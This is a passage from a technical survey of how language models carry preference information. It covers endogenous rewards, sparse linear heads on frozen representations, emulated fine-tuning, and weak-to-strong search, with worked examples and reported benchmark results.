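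The choice of language model is a bigger problem for the claim that the reward comes from text prediction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, and developers usually give such models preference training. The experiment supports the claim that output probabilities contain usable preference information, but it can't show that the information was there before preference training.

A second test shows that the reward responds to instructions. The test used pairs of responses suited to different fields, with a system prompt that described a field. The reward picked the response suited to academic work in 76.9% of cases with the prompt for academic work, but in only 30.4% with the prompt for entertainment. For each of the four fields, the matching prompt gave the highest accuracy.

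Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is closer to a model trained only on text, but the gain may come from sharpening, as in self-labelling with implicit rewards. A policy that maximized the endogenous reward would always produce the most probable response. In their example, the original model drifts into irrelevant Python code and the trained one gives a clear solution. Making likely text more likely could produce that change without any information about what people prefer. They also note that a second round would not improve the model further, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

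### Small heads on frozen representations

A more direct way to test hidden representations is to freeze the language model and train only a small head on top, because the head can use only what the representations already contain. Training the head still requires preference labels, which determine how much weight each feature gets.

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) trained a linear head on the 2,048 features of Llama 3.2 1B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning. They used preference pairs from a dataset of assistant dialogues and from Stanford Human Preferences. They added a penalty to the usual reward modelling loss, equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of the head's weights, which pushes most weights to zero.

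With the penalty, the head was more accurate on test pairs at every training set size, by at least 3%. On the dialogue data, it used about 4.5% of the features (roughly 90) after training on 800 pairs and 7.5% (roughly 150) after 3,200. Shi and colleagues cite this result for their argument about sample sizes. The exact share is weak evidence of how complicated human preferences are, because Yao and colleagues reduced the penalty as the dataset grew, which by itself lets the head use more features.

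The experiment is good evidence that a model has some preference information in its representations before preference training, but it is less clear what kind. In Stanford Human Preferences, voters seem to favour longer comments, so a head could do fairly well by using length. The agreement and disagreement phrases of Razin and colleagues give clearer evidence, since a single direction in the representations of models without preference training ranked nearly all the paraphrases correctly. However, telling "yes" from "no" is much easier than judging an essay.

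*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) extends the finding to more models. It mainly studies models that reason in hidden representations instead of words, but it also reports that reward classifiers work well on the representations of OLMo, Llama and Mistral. *Q-Probe* (2024) uses about 40,000 preference pairs to train a one-layer head on a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, leaving the language model itself unchanged. The model then writes 48 responses to each prompt, and the one the head scores highest is kept.

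*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear heads on frozen representations of images and text, using altered captions for the comparisons. The heads were strong reward models, but higher preference accuracy did not always mean better best-of-N selection. Which signals the heads picked up depended on the layer and the training comparisons. Retraining on checked outputs of the policy improved caption selection but lowered benchmark accuracy. The representations evidently contain several signals that can separate good responses from bad ones on a benchmark, and some of them are of little use for telling apart the responses a particular policy generates.

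### Emulated fine-tuning

If training changes a small model's output probabilities in an informative way, the change might also help a larger model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tested this with a method called emulated fine-tuning. It combines three models:

π_combined(y | x) = π_large(y | x) · [ π_tuned(y | x) / π_untuned(y | x) ] / Z(x).

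Here π_large is a large model without fine-tuning, and π_tuned and π_untuned are a small model with and without fine-tuning. This is the first section's formula for the best policy, with π_large as the reference model and log(π_tuned/π_untuned) in place of r/β.

Suppose a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, an example from Mitchell and colleagues, and only three responses are possible. The correct one is Paris. The probabilities are invented.

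| Response | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Log-ratio | Large, untuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1955" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 0.38 | +0.64 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| "Beijing" | 0.30 | 0.57 | +0.64 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning trained the small model to answer a question about a place with a place, but not to pick the right city. Both cities therefore have the same log-ratio, and the small model still gives Beijing the higher probability. The large model favors the right city over Beijing but often gives the year of birth instead. Combining the two means multiplying the large model's probabilities by the small model's ratios, which are 0.1 for the year and 1.9 for each city. This gives 0.04 for the year, 0.95 for the right city and 0.19 for Beijing, which are then divided by their sum, 1.18. The combined model gets its choice of city from the large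 model and its tendency to answer with a place from the small model's fine-tuning.

Computing Z(x) for real responses would again require summing over all possible text, so Mitchell and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time and normalize over the vocabulary. This is only an approximation, and it requires all the models to share the same vocabulary.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models, with 256 prompts from HH-RLHF and 256 from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 judged the responses. Combining a large untuned model with the log-ratio of a small pair produced nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from replacing the small tuned model with the large tuned one. The reverse combination, a small untuned model with the log-ratio of a large pair, mostly improved helpfulness. They conclude that factual knowledge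 depends mainly on the scale of pretraining and helpfulness mainly on the scale of fine-tuning.

GPT-4's judgements of accuracy are a rough measure. They matched human annotators' judgements of whether a response contained a factual error only 61% of the time, although the researchers sided with GPT-4 in 77% of the disagreements they checked.

The main results are also only partly about preferences. The tuned Llama 1 and Falcon models had learned by imitating conversations, and Llama 2 Chat had been trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning. The log-ratio therefore includes every difference between a chat model and a base model. In an experiment more relevant to preferences, Mitchell and colleagues trained one Llama 2 7B model with DPO for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then combined the two implicit rewards with weights λ and 1 − λ. Changing λ moved the responses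 smoothly from one goal to the other without new training, and a 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off than the 7-billion-parameter one.

The combination is less reliable for rare tokens. If the large model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the small untuned model gives it 0.00001, the combination makes the token 100 times as likely as it is under the small tuned model, even though both probabilities may be inaccurate. Mitchell and colleagues tried switching off this increase for tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely ones. They describe the benefit as mild, and it depended on the cutoff. Errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 at the loosest setting but rose to about 0.35 at the two stricter ones.

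### Weak-to-strong search

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the same log-ratio to select text that the large model has written, without changing the large model's probabilities. The search keeps W unfinished responses and repeats these steps:

1. The large model writes K continuations of each unfinished response, each L tokens long.
2. The small pair scores every result by its log-ratio so far, log π_tuned − log π_untuned.
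3. The W results with the highest scores go on to the next round.

The search returns the complete response with the highest log-ratio. Scoring unfinished responses relies on the theory from the previous section, in which the running total of an optimal policy's implicit reward tracks the value of the text so far. Since the small models take only text as input, their vocabulary can differ from the large model's, and the large model can even be a commercial one whose probabilities are not public.

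Zhou and colleagues first trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with DPO on artificial preferences and used it to steer models of up to 8 billion parameters. In summarization, their search method did better than the other steering methods and came close to training the large models directly. Emulated fine-tuning did better than the search at making film reviews positive, where changing single words is often enough.

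The general-instruction experiments used two public pairs, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each consisting of a 7-billion-parameter DPO model and the supervised model it started from. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Best-of-N uses the same log-ratio to choose among complete responses, and it samples as many responses as the search has candidates in each round.

| Large model | Alone | Best-of-N, Zephyr | Search, Zephyr | Best-of-N, Tulu | Search, Tulu |
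|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 22.4% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 36.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 19.8% |

The search raised every model's win rate by 3 to 5 points. Emulated fine-tuning, which could be tested only on the two Llama 2 models, changed the win rate by between −1.0 and +0.4 points. The small models' own responses score only 13.2% (Zephyr) and 9.5% (Tulu). Tulu is the more striking case because DPO had raised its own win rate by only 0.4 points, yet Tulu's log-ratio raised Llama 3 70B's win rate by 4.7 points. As with the Hamiltonian cycles, a model's implicit reward can be much more useful than the quality of its own responses suggests.

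Using beam search to find likely text, without the pair of small models, didn't help consistently. It changed the win rates of the four Llama models by between −1.0 and +0.5 points. This is evidence against Li and colleagues' proposal that a general reward can be read from the likelihoods of chat models, though searching for text is a different use from ranking fixed pairs of responses.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses, and Zephyr had learned from GPT-4's grades in UltraFeedback, so some of Zephyr's advantage as a guide may come from having learned the GPT-4 family's preferences. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs would have been a useful comparison, since it could also choose between continuations.

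The search can also exaggerate small errors in the log-ratio. In the example with three responses, suppose the log-ratio for "Beijing" is very slightly higher than for "Paris". Best-of-N then returns "Beijing" whenever the large model writes it at least once, which happens 34% of the time with four samples and 81% with sixteen. The same error would hardly change the combined probabilities in emulated fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues tested preferences about style and quality and leave open whether the search helps on tasks with a correct answer.

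The sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found also limits this approach, because a small pair may misjudge a larger model's responses if they contain phrases the pair's training didn't cover. The warning in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* applies to steering too, because the score has to distinguish between the large model's own candidates. The untuned model must also match the tuned one, since RewardBench accuracy fell to about chance with a mismatched reference model.

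### What preference training adds

Weak-to-strong search gives the best evidence here that preference training itself supplied useful information. Both untuned models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the log-ratio measures only what DPO changed.

DPO could have produced this log-ratio by teaching the model to recognize new qualities in a response, or by making the output probabilities depend on qualities that the representations already captured. The frozen-head experiments make the second explanation plausible, at least for simple preferences. If so, pretraining supplies the features, and the preference labels determine which of them should raise a response's probability.

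One could test this by training one linear head on the model's frozen representations from before DPO and another on those from after, using the same small set of labelled pairs. If the heads were equally accurate, DPO would have changed mainly how the model uses its features. If the second head were more accurate, DPO would also have made preference information easier to read from the representations. The test pairs should come from a different dataset than the DPO pairs, because otherwise the second head could benefit from what the model memorized during DPO.
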